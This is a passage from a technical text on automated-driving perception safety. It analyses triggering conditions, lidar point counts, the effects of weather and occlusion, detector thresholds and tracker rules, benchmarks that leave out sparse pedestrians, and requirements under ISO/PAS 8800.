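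Adee and colleagues then checked how well the network predicted misses in data set aside for testing. Its accuracy was 75.4% when given the weather, 76.1% with the state of the road, 76.3% with reflection and 71.6% with occlusion. Oddly, occlusion gave the worst predictions even though it was the strongest influence on the maps. The figures are hard to judge without the overall miss rate. If the detector missed a quarter of all cars, predicting "detected" every time would be 75% accurate.

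There may also be too little data. The grid has 140 cells, and occlusion, truncation and reflection have 16 combinations of states, which makes 2,240 entries. The recordings contain about 20,000 labelled instances, an average of about nine per entry, and many cells are empty.

### Finding conditions the experts left out

The network could only contain factors that the experts had thought of, so *Discovery of Perception Performance Limiting Triggering Conditions in Automated Driving* (Adee, Gansch and colleagues, 2021) looked for scenes that the network could not explain. The study used the same car and the same kind of data, with some urban driving, and dropped the grid. It used a random 80% of the data to fill the tables and searched the other 20% for such scenes.

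For each car in the test data, the researchers looked up the probability that the tables gave to what had actually happened. This would be low if, for example, the detector missed a fully visible car nearby. They then calculated a p-value, here the share of the training data in which the outcome was as improbable or more so. Because many cars share one table entry, the result is a range. If 300 of 9,999 training instances had a less probable outcome and 400 an equally probable one, the range would run from 300/10,000 to 701/10,000, or from 0.03 to about 0.07. About half of that range lies below the usual cut-off of 0.05, so the car would count as half a surprise. The researchers flagged a scene when surprises made up more than 5% of its cars, which means more than one surprise in a scene with 20 cars.

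The test flagged 3.68% of the test scenes on average, few enough for people to look at each one. Experts examined 62 scenes flagged for unexpected results in missed detections, and in 33 of them they could name at least one new factor that might be responsible. They named traffic density and vehicle dimensions 20 times each, the division into lanes 13 times, and vehicle activity (parked, stopped or moving) 11 times. Five scenes had cars loaded on a trailer. In eight scenes the experts suspected errors in the labels, so the detector may have been right.

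To test a suggested factor, the researchers added it to the network, filled in the tables again and counted the flagged scenes, which should be fewer if the factor is a good explanation. They tested only factors for which they had labels, so they did not test vehicle dimensions, which were suggested as often as traffic density.

| Change to the network | Change in flagged scenes | Experts' verdict |
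|---|---|---|
| Traffic density affects misses | −24.52% | Accepted |
| Traffic density affects occlusion | −49.50% | Accepted |
| Traffic density affects reflection | +7.82% | Rejected |
| Motorway or urban road affects misses | −4.20% | Inconclusive |
| Vehicle activity affects misses | +29.02% | Rejected |
| Truncation removed | +0.45% | Inconclusive |

The researchers could not settle the effect of urban roads because they had only 863 urban data points against 199,645 from motorways. (These add up to ten times the "around twenty thousand" instances that Adee and colleagues report elsewhere in the paper, and they do not explain the difference.)

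The result for traffic density complicates the earlier finding on occlusion. Dense traffic hides more cars and may also cause misses in other ways, so a simple comparison of hidden and visible cars mixes the two effects. In the thesis Adee separates them by working out what the miss rate would be if occluded cars appeared in all densities of traffic in their usual proportions:

P(miss | do(occluded)) = Σ P(miss | occluded, density) × P(density)

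The sum runs over the levels of density, and "do" means that the analyst sets the occlusion rather than observing it. In one cell, 40 to 60 metres along the road and 30 to 40 metres to the side, the correction raised the miss probability for largely occluded cars from 0.79 to 0.95. Adee points out that if the limit were 0.8, a developer who skipped the correction would have wrongly accepted the detector.

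This illustrates why the correction matters, but the direction of the change is surprising. If dense traffic brings both more occlusion and more misses, removing its influence should lower the figure. The relation may be reversed in that cell, or very few cars may have appeared so far to the side.

The two papers and the thesis show that recorded data can correct expert judgement, which none of the other methods does. They do not show that traffic density causes misses, and Adee accepts that a third factor could explain the association. The training and test data also came from the same drives, so neighbouring frames could appear in both sets, which makes the network look better than it is. The study covers only missed cars and does not trace any miss through to hazardous behaviour. It therefore found conditions for missed detections, and only some of those conditions would be triggering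 conditions in ISO's sense.

### Where does a condition begin?

All these methods treat a condition as either present or absent. That works for a car on a trailer but not for distance. Suppose a detector misses 1% of pedestrians at 30 metres, 4% at 50, 15% at 70 and 45% at 90. The miss rate rises gradually, so where "far away" begins depends on the rate the developers can tolerate. The condition begins just beyond 50 metres if they can tolerate 5%, and beyond 70 if they can tolerate 20%.

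Expósito Jiménez and colleagues define heavy rain as more than 7.6 millimetres an hour. This figure grades the weather, and a lidar may start to fail at a different rate of rainfall. *Safety of the Intended Functionality Concept Integration into a Validation Tool Suite* proposes comparing results with those in good conditions, which ties the threshold for a triggering condition to the system under test. Developers still have to decide how large a drop in performance counts, so the threshold depends on what they require of the detector as much as on how it performs.

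Whether a condition counts as triggering can also depend on how long it lasts. Czarnecki and Kuwajima suggest describing dangerous errors as patterns over time, such as the total time for which the detector misses an obstacle during the approach. Spray that hides a pedestrian for two seconds would then cause a dangerous error, but a tenth of a second might not be long enough.

Combinations of factors are harder to deal with. The pedestrian in the earlier example produces 20 returns, and the detector needs eight. If moderate rain halves the returns and a dark coat does the same, either one alone leaves ten, and the detector finds her. Both together leave five, and it does not. An engineer who tests one factor at a time will pass both and miss the failure. The number of combinations also grows quickly. Thirty factors that are each present or absent make 435 pairs and 4,060 sets of three. A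 Bayesian network can represent combinations in principle, but as the count of table entries showed, there are far more of them than the data can cover.

ISO's model can accommodate this, since Czarnecki and Kuwajima define a triggering condition as a combination of scenario conditions. But if the combination may include anything, it can grow until it describes the entire scene, including details such as the pedestrian's exact pose. Every miss then has a triggering condition, but this doesn't help the engineer predict whether the system will detect the next pedestrian.

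### Misses that nobody can explain

Some misses may not correspond to any factor that a person could name, such as rain, clothing or distance. A neural network can change its output after a very small change in its input. It might detect a pedestrian in one frame and miss the same pedestrian in the next, in the same coat and the same light, because a few lidar points have moved by a centimetre.

The best evidence for this in the studies above is that the experts could not name a new factor in 29 of 62 scenes. They also could not name one in 56 of 121 scenes flagged for occlusion and 10 of 23 flagged for reflection. Adee and colleagues class these scenes as "acceptable random occurrences", an unfortunate name because nobody had judged whether the misses were acceptably safe.

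The 29 is not a reliable count of misses without a nameable cause, because a statistical test will flag some scenes by chance. The researchers say only that the experts could not offer an explanation, and two other experts might have found one. People also often name the cause afterwards. Adee mentions that Volvo's system for detecting large animals failed on kangaroos in Australia because of the way they move. "Hopping animal" is a valid triggering condition, but it apparently wasn't on the list beforehand.

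A defender of the concept can reply that a triggering condition only has to be useful for testing and need not be a law of nature. *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* takes roughly this view, noting that developers can use triggering events for perception as test scenarios once they have identified them. The reply seems right for conditions that vary by degree. A team can test at 5, 10 and 20 millimetres of rain an hour without knowing where heavy rain begins. The reply also helps with traffic density, which crudely summarises many things that happen to a laser beam but is easy for a test team to record and vary.

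The reply is only partly convincing for combinations, because a team can test only a few of the thousands and must already suspect which ones are dangerous to choose them. It fails for misses without a nameable factor. A team can't stage a condition it can't describe, or collect more examples of it. Nor can the developers exclude the condition from the ODD, because the car couldn't recognise when to switch the function off. A detector could therefore pass every test on the list and still lose pedestrians because of an untested combination or a condition no one can describe.

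The team can still count misses it cannot explain. If it records ordinary driving inside the ODD and notes every pedestrian the detector loses, it can calculate a miss rate for that kind of driving without knowing why each pedestrian was lost.

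## How sparse lidar returns make a vehicle lose a target

Distance, rain and dark clothing all reduce the number of points a lidar gets back from a person. The earlier example assumed 20 returns from a pedestrian on a dry night and five in heavy rain. Engineers can estimate the dry figure from the sensor's geometry. Whether the car loses the pedestrian depends on how the detector handles so few points and how long the tracker keeps a target without new detections.

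### How many points a pedestrian returns

A lidar sends out its pulses at fixed angular steps, Δφ from side to side and Δθ up and down. At a distance R, neighbouring pulses land about R·Δφ apart horizontally and R·Δθ apart vertically, with the angles in radians. Dividing the person's width and height by these gaps gives the number of pulses that hit her:

returns ≈ (width / (R·Δφ)) × (height / (R·Δθ))

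At 50 metres, a lidar with angular steps of 0.2° horizontally and 0.4° vertically (0.0035 and 0.0070 radians) places its pulses 17 and 35 centimetres apart. On a person 0.5 metres wide and 1.7 metres tall, that makes 2.9 columns and 4.9 rows, or about 14 points. At 100 metres both gaps double, so the count falls to a quarter, between 3 and 4.

These counts are averages. At 100 metres the rows are 70 centimetres apart, so two or three rows and one or two columns of pulses hit the pedestrian. She may return two points in one sweep and six in the next, even if only the exact direction of the pulses has changed.

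The formula also assumes evenly spaced rows, which many lidars don't have. In *MR-LiDAR*, Cui, Cao and colleagues (2026) mounted four lidars in turn at the side of a campus road and drove the same kinds of target past each. Their 80-beam sensor concentrates its beams near the horizon, where road users are. It put 21 beams on a car at 40 metres, whereas 80 evenly spaced beams would have put seven. Their 128-beam sensor returned almost the same number of points as the 80-beam one, because its 48 extra beams all point above the horizon. The number of beams alone is therefore a poor guide to how many points a sensor will return from a road user.

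Small road users return the fewest points at a given distance. The 128-beam sensor received roughly as many points from a bicycle at about 20 metres as from a car at 40. By the inverse-square rule, this implies that the bicycle presents about a quarter of the car's area to the laser.

Older sensors produce much sparser returns. The lidar in nuScenes, a public data set of 1,000 20-second scenes from Boston and Singapore, has 32 beams spread over 40°, which puts the rows about 1.3° apart (Caesar, Bankiti and colleagues, *nuScenes*, 2019). *Scalability in Perception for Autonomous Driving* (Sun, Kretzschmar and colleagues, 2019) reports an average of 34,000 points per frame in the same data, or about one point every third of a degree along each row. At this spacing, the formula gives two or three points for the pedestrian at 50 metres instead of 14.

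### Dark clothing, rain, spray and occlusion

The formula counts the pulses that hit the pedestrian, but some of their echoes are too weak to register. For a surface wider than the beam, the strength of the echo is roughly proportional to

ρ · e^(−2αR) / R²

Here ρ is the share of the light the surface reflects, and α is how strongly the air weakens the light per metre. The 2 is there because the light travels out and back.

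If a pale coat reflects 40% of the light and a dark one 10%, the dark coat's echo is a quarter as strong. In clear air it fades below the sensor's limit at half the distance. A lidar that can just register the pale coat at 140 metres can just register the dark one at 70. Well inside that limit the dark coat costs few points, and near it many points go at once. (Real clothing is patchy, so a few points may still come back from a face or a reflective shoe.)

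Rain raises α. With an invented value of 0.005 per metre, the echo from 70 metres loses half its strength and the echo from 35 metres about 30%. Rain also adds points where there is no object. In recordings of heavy rain in Seoul and thick fog near Gangneung, Lee, Jung and Kim's detector reported vehicles that did not exist (*Toward Robust LiDAR based 3D Object Detection via Density-Aware Adaptive Thresholding*, 2024). Software can try to remove such points, but a filter that deleted every weak echo would also delete those from the dark coat. Sun and colleagues suggest that an echo that is both weak and stretched out in time is a strong sign of dust, fog or rain, but that weakness alone is not enough.

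Spray from the tyres of a vehicle ahead acts like a small, dense patch of rain. It stays in front of the sensor for as long as the car follows that vehicle, so it can hide a person for many sweeps in a row.

Occlusion removes points however strong the laser is. If a parked car hides the pedestrian up to a height of one metre, only her top 0.7 metres is visible, and her point count at 50 metres drops from 14 to about six. Cui and colleagues measured such losses by driving a car behind a parked vehicle and comparing the point count at each position with the count from an unobstructed run. When the car was partly hidden, the median loss was 78% for the 128-beam sensor and 90% for the 32-beam one. Even the two densest sensors returned fewer than ten points in some of the frames where the car was most hidden.

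Darkness made almost no difference to the number of lidar points. At matched positions, the ratio of the day and night counts stayed between 0.98 and 1.04, as expected of a sensor that supplies its own light.

### From points to a score

*PointPillars* (Lang, Vora and colleagues, 2018) describes a lidar detector that later studies often use as a baseline. The detector divides the ground into 16-centimetre squares and treats the space above each as a column, or pillar. On the KITTI driving data set, about 97% of the pillars are empty, and most of the others hold only a few lidar points.

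The network describes each point by nine numbers: its three coordinates, its reflectance, its distance from the average of the points in its pillar (three numbers) and its offset from the pillar's centre (two). It has room for 100 points per pillar and fills unused places with zeros. A small trained layer turns each point's nine numbers into 64 features, and the pillar keeps the highest value of each feature among its points. This produces an image-like grid of the ground seen from above, with 64 values per square instead of three colours. An ordinary image network then scores how well each place in the grid matches template boxes, which for a pedestrian measure 0.6 by 0.8 by 1.73 metres.

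The pedestrian's 14 points at 50 metres fall into perhaps three or four pillars. Together the points span most of her height and form a narrow, upright outline. When a pillar contains only two or three points, the highest value of each feature comes from a very small sample. There may be no point on her head to indicate her height, or none at her sides to indicate her width.

Training turns this loss of detail into a low score. Suppose that pedestrians produced 95% of the training patterns with 14 points in that arrangement, but only 30% of the patterns with three points, and that posts and bushes produced the rest. A network that scored both patterns at 0.95 would be wrong most of the time on the second, and training would push that score down. PointPillars trains with a "focal loss", which gives less weight to examples the network already gets right. This changes the scores but should keep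 their order. The low score is therefore a reasonable response to weak evidence, and the danger comes from how the car uses it.

Lang and colleagues limited their pedestrian network for KITTI to an area 48 metres ahead and 20 metres to either side, so pedestrians outside that area never get a score. A car at 100 km/h needs about 55 metres to stop under hard braking of 7 metres per second squared, so the network's range would be too short for that car even if every lidar pulse came back.

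### From a score to a miss

The threshold makes the decision. Lee and colleagues ran PointPillars on KITTI at three thresholds and counted cars:

| Threshold | Share of real cars found | Share of boxes that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 89.5% | 64.6% |
| 0.5 | 80.7% | 84.7% |
| 0.7 | 65.5% | 94.3% |

For every 100 real cars, lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.3 lets the detector find about nine that it would otherwise miss, but adds about 34 false boxes. The cars missed at high thresholds are mostly far away, where there are few lidar points. At 0.7, detections beyond 40 metres dropped sharply.

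*Safe Perception* (2022), a study of monitors for perception software, also tested PointPillars, counting an object as found if any box overlapped it. It reports that changing the threshold by 0.1 made PointPillars miss an entire truck directly in front of the vehicle. At thresholds of 0.3 or lower, most of the objects still missed were hidden ones.

Distant objects score lower, so an obvious remedy is to lower the score threshold as distance increases. Lee and colleagues set the threshold to −0.00002d² − 0.0061d + 0.6828, where d is the distance in metres. This gives 0.62 at 10 metres and 0.33 at 50. Beyond a maximum distance, they use a constant threshold so that it does not fall too low.

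The results don't support the rule as a way of finding more objects. Compared with a fixed threshold of 0.5, it found fewer cars with all four detectors they tried:

| Detector | Cars found, fixed | Cars found, curve | Correct boxes, fixed | Correct boxes, curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointPillars | 80.7% | 78.6% | 84.7% | 81.3% |
| SECOND | 80.8% | 79.2% | 85.6% | 82.3% |
| PointRCNN | 89.9% | 84.9% | 84.8% | 81.5% |
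| PV-RCNN | 96.9% | 89.3% | 73.1% | 79.2% |

For the first three, the share of correct boxes also fell. With PV-RCNN, missed cars rose from 3.1% to 10.7%. Lee and colleagues present the rule as an improvement because it narrows the gap between the two percentages, but a detector that found only half of all cars, with only half its boxes correct, would have no gap. They don't break the final results down by distance, so the curve may have helped with distant cars while doing harm with nearby ones. The published constants are also puzzling, because the constant that takes over is 0.6, which is supposed to be the curve's value at the maximum distance, but the curve passes 0.6 at about 13 metres.

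The evidence on weather consists of individual scenes in which false vehicles in fog and rain disappeared while the real ones remained. These scenes are encouraging but don't show how often this happens. Despite the paper's title, the rule depends on distance, not point density, so a pedestrian with 14 points and one with five get the same threshold if both are 50 metres away.

Other researchers have used the points themselves. Lambert, Takeuchi and Takeda, in *Optimizing Learned Object Detection on Point Clouds from 3D Lidars*, filtered KITTI's training labels by how sparse an object should be at its range. *Point Density-Aware Voxels for LiDAR 3D Object Detection* (2022) feeds the logarithm of the number of points in a box into the part of the network that sets its score. *GACE* (2023) leaves the detector unchanged and then computes a new confidence from the geometry of the box and the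 points in it. The last two methods can in principle tell the 14-point pedestrian from the five-point one. They can rank weak candidates better, so a given threshold accepts more people and fewer bushes, but they can't recover a shape the laser never recorded.

More recent work tends to add a second sensor. *Point Virtual Transformer* (2026) notes that detectors of the PointPillars type still do much worse on distant objects, and discusses methods that fill the gaps with artificial points estimated from camera images, though these points add noise. *ATN3D* (2026) combines lidar with radar for very sparse scenes. According to the paper, very few works deal with long range, and existing studies have not explicitly addressed sparse returns in bad weather. If that is right, little research has addressed the kind of problem in the running example.

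### How the tracker keeps or deletes a target

A missed detection becomes dangerous only if the tracker also loses the pedestrian. Sun and colleagues describe a simple tracker in enough detail to follow. They built it for the Waymo Open Dataset, a collection of 20-second recordings from American cities, and it repeats four steps ten times a second:

1. It predicts where each tracked object should be now, assuming constant velocity. A Kalman filter does this, and later blends the prediction with the new measurement according to how uncertain each is.
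2. It discards detections that score below 0.2.
3. It pairs the remaining detections with the predictions so that the total overlap is as large as possible. A pair counts only if the boxes overlap by at least 0.5, measured as the shared volume divided by the combined volume.
4. It updates a score for each track. A matched track gains the score of its detection, an unmatched one loses 0.3, and the total stays between 0 and 3.

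A track is "pending" until the tracker is confident enough to report it, then "live", and finally "dead", after which no detection can revive it. Sun and colleagues don't say at which scores a track changes state. Suppose it dies when its score reaches zero. If the detector has found a pedestrian clearly for several frames and her track has a score of 3, the tenth miss deletes the track, after one second. If the detector has found her three times with a score of 0.3 each time, the total is 0.9 and the third miss deletes the track. The tracker therefore drops the people with the fewest lidar returns after the fewest misses.

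The tracker can lose such a person even without a long gap in detections. If the detector finds her with an average score s and misses her with probability m, her track's score changes by (1 − m)·s − 0.3·m per frame on average. When s is 0.3, this change is negative for any m above 0.5, so the score can fall until the track is lost even though the detector finds her in nearly half of all frames.

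The tracker can also fail to match a new detection to an existing track. The pedestrian template in this tracker's detector is about 0.9 metres across, so two boxes overlap by less than 0.5 once their centres are more than 30 centimetres apart. Caesar and colleagues give the average speed of a walking pedestrian in nuScenes as 1.3 metres per second. If a pedestrian walking at that speed stops just as a gap of three frames begins, the predicted position overshoots by 39 centimetres. The tracker may then start a new track for her even though the detector has found her again.

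Many trackers confirm a new track only after a set number of detections in a row, because otherwise every false box would become an obstacle. If the rule is three and the detector misses 30% of frames at random, confirmation takes an average of 6.4 frames. At 10 frames per second, a car travelling at 50 km/h covers almost nine metres in that time. A pedestrian whose track has been deleted must be confirmed again in the same way.

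### Misses that come in runs

Suppose a tracker deletes a track after three misses in a row, and the detector misses the target in 30% of frames. If misses were independent from frame to frame, the chance of missing the target in three given frames would be 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 0.027.

Misses in successive frames aren't independent, because the dark coat, rain or parked car that caused one miss is still there a tenth of a second later. If a miss is followed by another with probability 0.9, the overall miss rate can still be 30%, provided that a detection is followed by a miss only about 4% of the time. The chance of missing all three frames is then 0.3 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.243, nine times the 0.027 it would be if the misses were independent.

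The difference grows with the length of the run. The table also gives the chance that such a run occurs somewhere within 50 frames, a five-second approach:

| Event | Independent frames | A miss repeats with probability 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Three given frames all missed | 2.7% | 24.3% |
| Three or more in a row within 50 frames | 62% | 85% |
| Ten given frames all missed | 0.0006% | 11.6% |
| Ten or more in a row within 50 frames | 0.02% | about 50% |

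A tracker that drops a target after three misses will often lose this pedestrian under either assumption. If it waits for ten misses, it almost never loses the pedestrian when the frames are independent, but it still does in about half of approaches when they are not. The miss rate alone is not enough to determine which assumption holds.

The 0.9 is an assumption, and real misses will not follow such a simple rule. There is some evidence that lidar misses come in long runs. Caesar and colleagues ran the same kind of tracker on the output of two lidar detectors and one camera detector, and measured the longest gap in each track. The camera detector had the shortest gaps, although it broke its tracks most often and one of the lidar detectors was much better overall.

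### Metres lost and ghosts gained

If the probability that one miss follows another is 0.9, a run of misses lasts ten frames on average, or one second. Suppose a run of this length begins when a car is 45 metres from a pedestrian standing in its lane, the distance at which it would have started to brake. The tracker deletes her track after three missed frames. When the run ends, the tracker needs three detections to confirm her again, so she is missing or unconfirmed for 1.3 seconds.

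At 50 km/h the car covers 18 metres in that time. It still has 27 metres left and needs 14 to stop, so she is safe. At 80 km/h it covers 29 metres and has 16 left, but needs 35. It hits her at about 59 km/h, whereas a car that had begun to brake at 45 metres would have stopped with ten metres to spare. (This assumes braking at 7 metres per second squared and no delay in the brakes.)

Keeping tracks for longer, say three seconds instead of 0.3, would reduce lost targets, but the tracker would also keep false objects for longer. If six false tracks a minute get through confirmation, a hypothetical but not unreasonable rate, an average of 0.03 of them will be present at any moment under the short rule and 0.3 under the long one, giving the car ten times as many occasions to brake unnecessarily. Lee and colleagues describe a case in which their detector mistook roadside bushes for vehicles moving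 into the lane, and the car stopped suddenly.

A real person also leaves a ghost if she walks behind a wall and stops, because the tracker still predicts that she is moving at 1.3 metres per second. After three seconds, the ghost is almost four metres away from her, possibly in the road. A three-second-old prediction is a poor guide to a person's position even if she is still in view of the other sensors.

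A more selective rule would keep a track longer only where something blocks the view, since a hidden person is probably still there. This helps when parked cars hide a pedestrian, but less when she wears a dark coat, because then nothing blocks the view and the pulses that hit her don't return to the sensor.

### Measured losses by distance and weather

Sun and colleagues published results for pedestrians by distance, using a PointPillars detector and the tracker described above. They measured detection by average precision, which is the share of predicted boxes that are correct, averaged over all levels of recall (the share of real pedestrians found). Tracking accuracy starts at 100 and loses a point for each miss, false object or switched identity per 100 real pedestrians. The columns headed "sparse included" also count pedestrians with five or fewer lidar points and others whom the labellers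 marked as hard.

| Distance | Detection | Detection, sparse included | Tracking | Tracking, sparse included |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 30 m | 71.3 | 68.6 | 52.5 | 51.4 |
| 30 to 50 m | 60.1 | 55.2 | 37.6 | 36.5 |
| Over 50 m | 47.0 | 37.9 | 22.3 | 21.3 |

Including people with sparse lidar returns lowers average precision by 2.7 points at close range and by 9.1 points beyond 50 metres. The lowered scores still include the easier cases, which raise the average, so detection of people with sparse returns must be considerably worse than these scores suggest.

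Over all distances, the tracker recorded 49 misses, 12 false objects and 0.5 switched identities per 100 pedestrians. The misses include people it detected but boxed inaccurately, because a box that overlaps the person by less than 0.5 counts as a miss. Sun and colleagues say that poor placement or shape may explain many of the misses. The scoring uses the confidence cutoff that gives the best total, counting a missed person and a false one equally. A car on the road would probably use a lower cutoff.

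These figures are seven years old and newer detectors do better, so they are useful mainly for the pattern. Newer measurements of the number of lidar points show the same pattern. Cui and colleagues could obtain 40 points from a car only up to about 20 metres away with a 16-beam sensor, but beyond 80 metres with a 128-beam sensor.

Sparse lidar returns impair the detection of thin objects most. On nuScenes, the lidar detector PointPillars reached an average precision of 68.4 for cars and 59.7 for pedestrians but only 1.1 for bicycles. A camera detector reached 24.5 for bicycles, and Caesar and colleagues attribute the difference to the small number of lidar returns from a bicycle.

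Combining several lidar sweeps improves detection. When Caesar and colleagues gave PointPillars ten sweeps instead of one, its average score over all classes rose from 21.9 to 28.8, with most of the gain coming from the first five. But ten sweeps at 20 per second span about half a second. A walking pedestrian moves 60 centimetres in that time, more than their own width, so their points smear. Combining sweeps also doesn't help detect a person who is hidden in all of them.

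PointPillars' published score was 6% lower on the rainy part of nuScenes than on the whole dataset. The labellers called a scene rainy if there were drops on the windscreen, whether or not rain was falling, so the result is of little use for predicting performance in a downpour.

At night the same detector scored 36% lower. This is hard to reconcile with Cui and colleagues, who found that darkness does not change the number of lidar points, although they compared only cars and SUVs. Caesar and colleagues mention that the night scenes contain very few objects and that poorly visible objects are harder to label. The drop may therefore come mostly from the data, and a developer who listed "night" as a triggering condition for the lidar on this evidence could be mistaken about the cause.

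### People whom the benchmarks leave out

All these scores omit some of the people whom a lidar is most likely to lose. The nuScenes data set labels an object only if at least one lidar or radar point falls on it. Fong, Liong and colleagues (2025) explain in *nuScenes Revisited* that they discarded boxes without points because these probably belonged to hidden or distant objects. MMDetection3D, a widely used software toolkit, generally treats only boxes with at least one point as valid.

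Waymo's instructions for its tracking contest, *3D Tracking*, similarly exclude labelled boxes that contain no lidar points in the frame, and count boxes with one to five points only at the harder of two levels. KITTI's organisers stopped counting almost completely hidden objects as misses in June 2015, according to cvlibs' *Object Tracking Evaluation 2012*. Cui and colleagues went furthest and removed every frame with fewer than 40 points on the target. With the lidar and pedestrian from the start of this chapter, that threshold would exclude any pedestrian more than 30 metres away.

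The rules make sense for comparing detectors, because a labeller can't place a box accurately around two points, and it seems unfair to penalise a lidar detector for missing a person the lidar did not register. But an assessment of vehicle safety needs the cases these rules remove, since a person who returns no points is the clearest example of a performance insufficiency.

Leaving out pedestrians who return few or no lidar points can understate a detector's miss rate, as an invented example shows. Of 100 pedestrians, 80 return more than five points each, and the detector misses eight of them. Another 12 return one to five points, and it misses eight of those. The last eight return none, so it misses them all. The miss rate is 10% at Waymo's easier level, which counts only the first group, 17% at the harder level, which also counts the second, and 24% for all 100 pedestrians.

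Tracking scores have the same gap. If a pedestrian returns no lidar points for a second, Waymo's scoring excludes her from those ten frames, even though that is when the car most needs the track. A tracker that deletes her track immediately is penalized only for the frames after she reappears, while it waits to confirm her again.

Developers can fill the gap if another source shows where the person was. Cui and colleagues filmed their targets from a drone, so they could mark a car's position even when the lidar received no returns from it, and they used the unfiltered recordings to analyse occlusion. Developers can also interpolate between the frames before and after a gap, which takes less effort. The nuScenes labellers already did this to speed up their work, so the positions of many lost pedestrians probably existed before the empty boxes were thrown away.

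## Specifying what a learned detector must detect

A pedestrian 50 metres away may return 14 lidar points or five, and may be pushing a pram, bending down or standing half behind a van. Nobody can list every point pattern that distinguishes a person from a bush, so developers train a network on labelled recordings instead of programming a rule. The recordings then partly define what the network must detect. ISO/PAS 8800 defines an AI model as a construct that makes predictions "without being completely defined by human knowledge", as quoted in *What's Really Different with AI?* (2025). The trade publication All About Industries goes further and calls the data set part of the specification.

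A training set is an unusual specification because it gives the right answer only for recorded scenes. If no recording shows a person carrying a ladder, the developers still know that the car should detect such a person, but the network has no example from which to learn this.

### Whether anyone can verify such a component

Verifying a component means checking it against its specification. A sceptic can therefore argue that nobody can verify a learned detector. A complete specification would give the correct boxes for every possible lidar sweep, and engineers who could write one wouldn't need to train a detector. Recordings can't serve as the specification either, because a training set is necessarily incomplete, as Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki argued in 2017. On this view, a test shows only that the detector agrees with the labellers about some scenes.

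A specification can state how often a detector may miss a person without describing every input. Similarly, a hospital can require a blood test to find 99% of infections without knowing how the test works, as long as a slower method can establish who is infected. For a detector, a labeller or a second sensor can usually establish where the person stood, so engineers can count the misses. Czarnecki and Kuwajima take this approach. They model the tracker and planner exactly, because engineers can inspect that code, and describe the sensor and detector together by a probability of error that engineers have to estimate through testing.

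This reply works, but it produces a weaker kind of specification. A requirement to detect 99% of pedestrians means little until someone specifies which pedestrians. Suppose a detector finds 99.9% of people within 30 metres and 80% of those further away. It finds about 99% in a data set where 95% of the people are near, and about 90% where half of them are. The data set therefore matters again, this time because it determines the mix of near and distant people. A single missed person also doesn't violate this kind of requirement, so engineers can estimate a detection rate but can't guarantee anything about the next pedestrian.

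### The route through clause 9 of ISO/PAS 8800

Clause 9 of ISO/PAS 8800 covers how to derive safety requirements for AI. Its subheadings, as listed in the published edition's table of contents, include refining the input space, restricting output insufficiencies, and designing metrics and thresholds. According to Mickle and Nelson's *Navigating AI Safety with ISO 8800* (2025), the clause's objectives are that developers should arrive at a complete and consistent set of requirements, refine it as they learn from tests, and state the AI system's limits over its input space.

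**The vehicle-level requirement.** Developers start with the safety requirements that the vehicle-level analysis assigns to the AI. Abbaspour and colleagues list further inputs, including general safety properties and insufficiencies found in operation. Hawkins's stop-sign example starts with a permissible number of missed signs per 1,000 miles. Dividing this by the number of signs over that distance gives the permissible probability of missing any one sign. The system architect then works out how many frames must contain a detection, and the car's braking performance determines the distance within which signs must be detected. The detector must therefore find stop signs in 95% of frames in which one stands within 80 metres.

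Hawkins gives no figure for the permissible misses, so nobody can check the step to 95%. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) objects more generally that ISO/PAS 8800 assumes someone has already broken down the vehicle's acceptable risk into error rates for its components. According to the paper, nobody has done this for automation level 3, where the car drives itself but a person must take over on request. The next chapter covers where such a figure could come from.

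**The input space.** Hawkins calls the description of the world the semantic input space and the description of the data the syntactic input space. For a lidar that detects pedestrians, the semantic input space might include rain of up to 10 millimetres an hour and clothing that reflects at least 10% of the lidar's light. The syntactic input space might include the number of sweeps per second.

Even a short list of features produces many combinations. Hawkins names six features: rain, fog, glare, ambient light, how much of the sign is hidden, and damage to it. Each has three or four levels, which makes 1,728 combinations, and one of his data requirements is to include samples of every viable one. His data set has about 52,000 images in 43 classes of sign, or roughly 1,200 per class. Unless many combinations are impossible, each class averages less than one image per combination. His developers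 add synthetic images where real ones of heavy rain are scarce.

**Limits on wrong outputs.** Mickle and Nelson, who work for a software vendor and a safety consultancy, give an example requirement that the probability of missing a nearby pedestrian in two consecutive frames must stay below one in a million per hour. They note that this probability may be impossible to compute for a complex input space, so they refine the requirement into two. The detector must never miss a nearby pedestrian in two consecutive frames during what appears to be 100 million hours of driving, and the developers must show that they tested enough different types of pedestrian.

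The refinement is much stricter than the original. A detector just inside the original limit would produce about 100 pairs of consecutive misses in 100 million hours. The choice of two frames is also hard to defend. At ten frames a second, two misses last a fifth of a second, a gap most trackers would bridge. A detector that misses every other frame never breaks the rule, although the tracker might well lose the pedestrian.

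**Metrics and thresholds.** Hawkins combines his limits on missed signs, false signs and position errors in one measure, mean average precision, which must be at least 0.90. A detector that finds the sign in 90% of frames and never outputs a false box has an average precision of 0.90, so it passes even though it fails the 95% requirement. Hawkins tells developers to justify the threshold against the original requirements, but they couldn't justify 0.90 for images of signs within 80 metres.

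Plainly worded requirements can also contain mistakes. He requires that, where there is no sign, the component "shall not detect a stop sign with a probability > 99% per frame". He presumably means that it should be right in more than 99% of such frames, but the literal wording permits a false detection in 98% of them.

**The duty to report.** Developers must identify any AI safety requirement that the system meets in only part of its input space, and report it to the developers of the surrounding system. Suppose the lidar detector meets its requirement out to 80 metres in dry weather but only to 60 metres in rain. The vehicle's developers can then lower the top speed in rain, add a radar or exclude rain from the operational design domain. In Hawkins's example, the chosen model reaches 0.90 only up to a haze level of 0.5. His requirement includes "high" fog, so if such fog lies above that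 level, the model's developers must report the shortfall.

This may be the most useful rule in the clause, because it turns a failed test into information that somebody else can act on. But what gets reported depends on how finely the developers divide the input space. Suppose the detector misses people in pale coats in 1% of frames and people in dark coats in 9%, and the data contain equal numbers of each. The average is 5%, so a team with a 5% limit has to report dark coats only if it separates them from pale ones. The rule therefore gives developers some incentive to divide the input space less finely.

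### Three ways to write the lost-target requirement

Developers could limit how often a detector loses pedestrians by setting a minimum average precision on a data set, a maximum share of missed frames, or a maximum probability per encounter that the car loses the person for too long. Suppose they test two detectors on 100 recorded encounters with a pedestrian in the lane. Each encounter lasts five seconds, or 50 frames, for a total of 5,000 frames.

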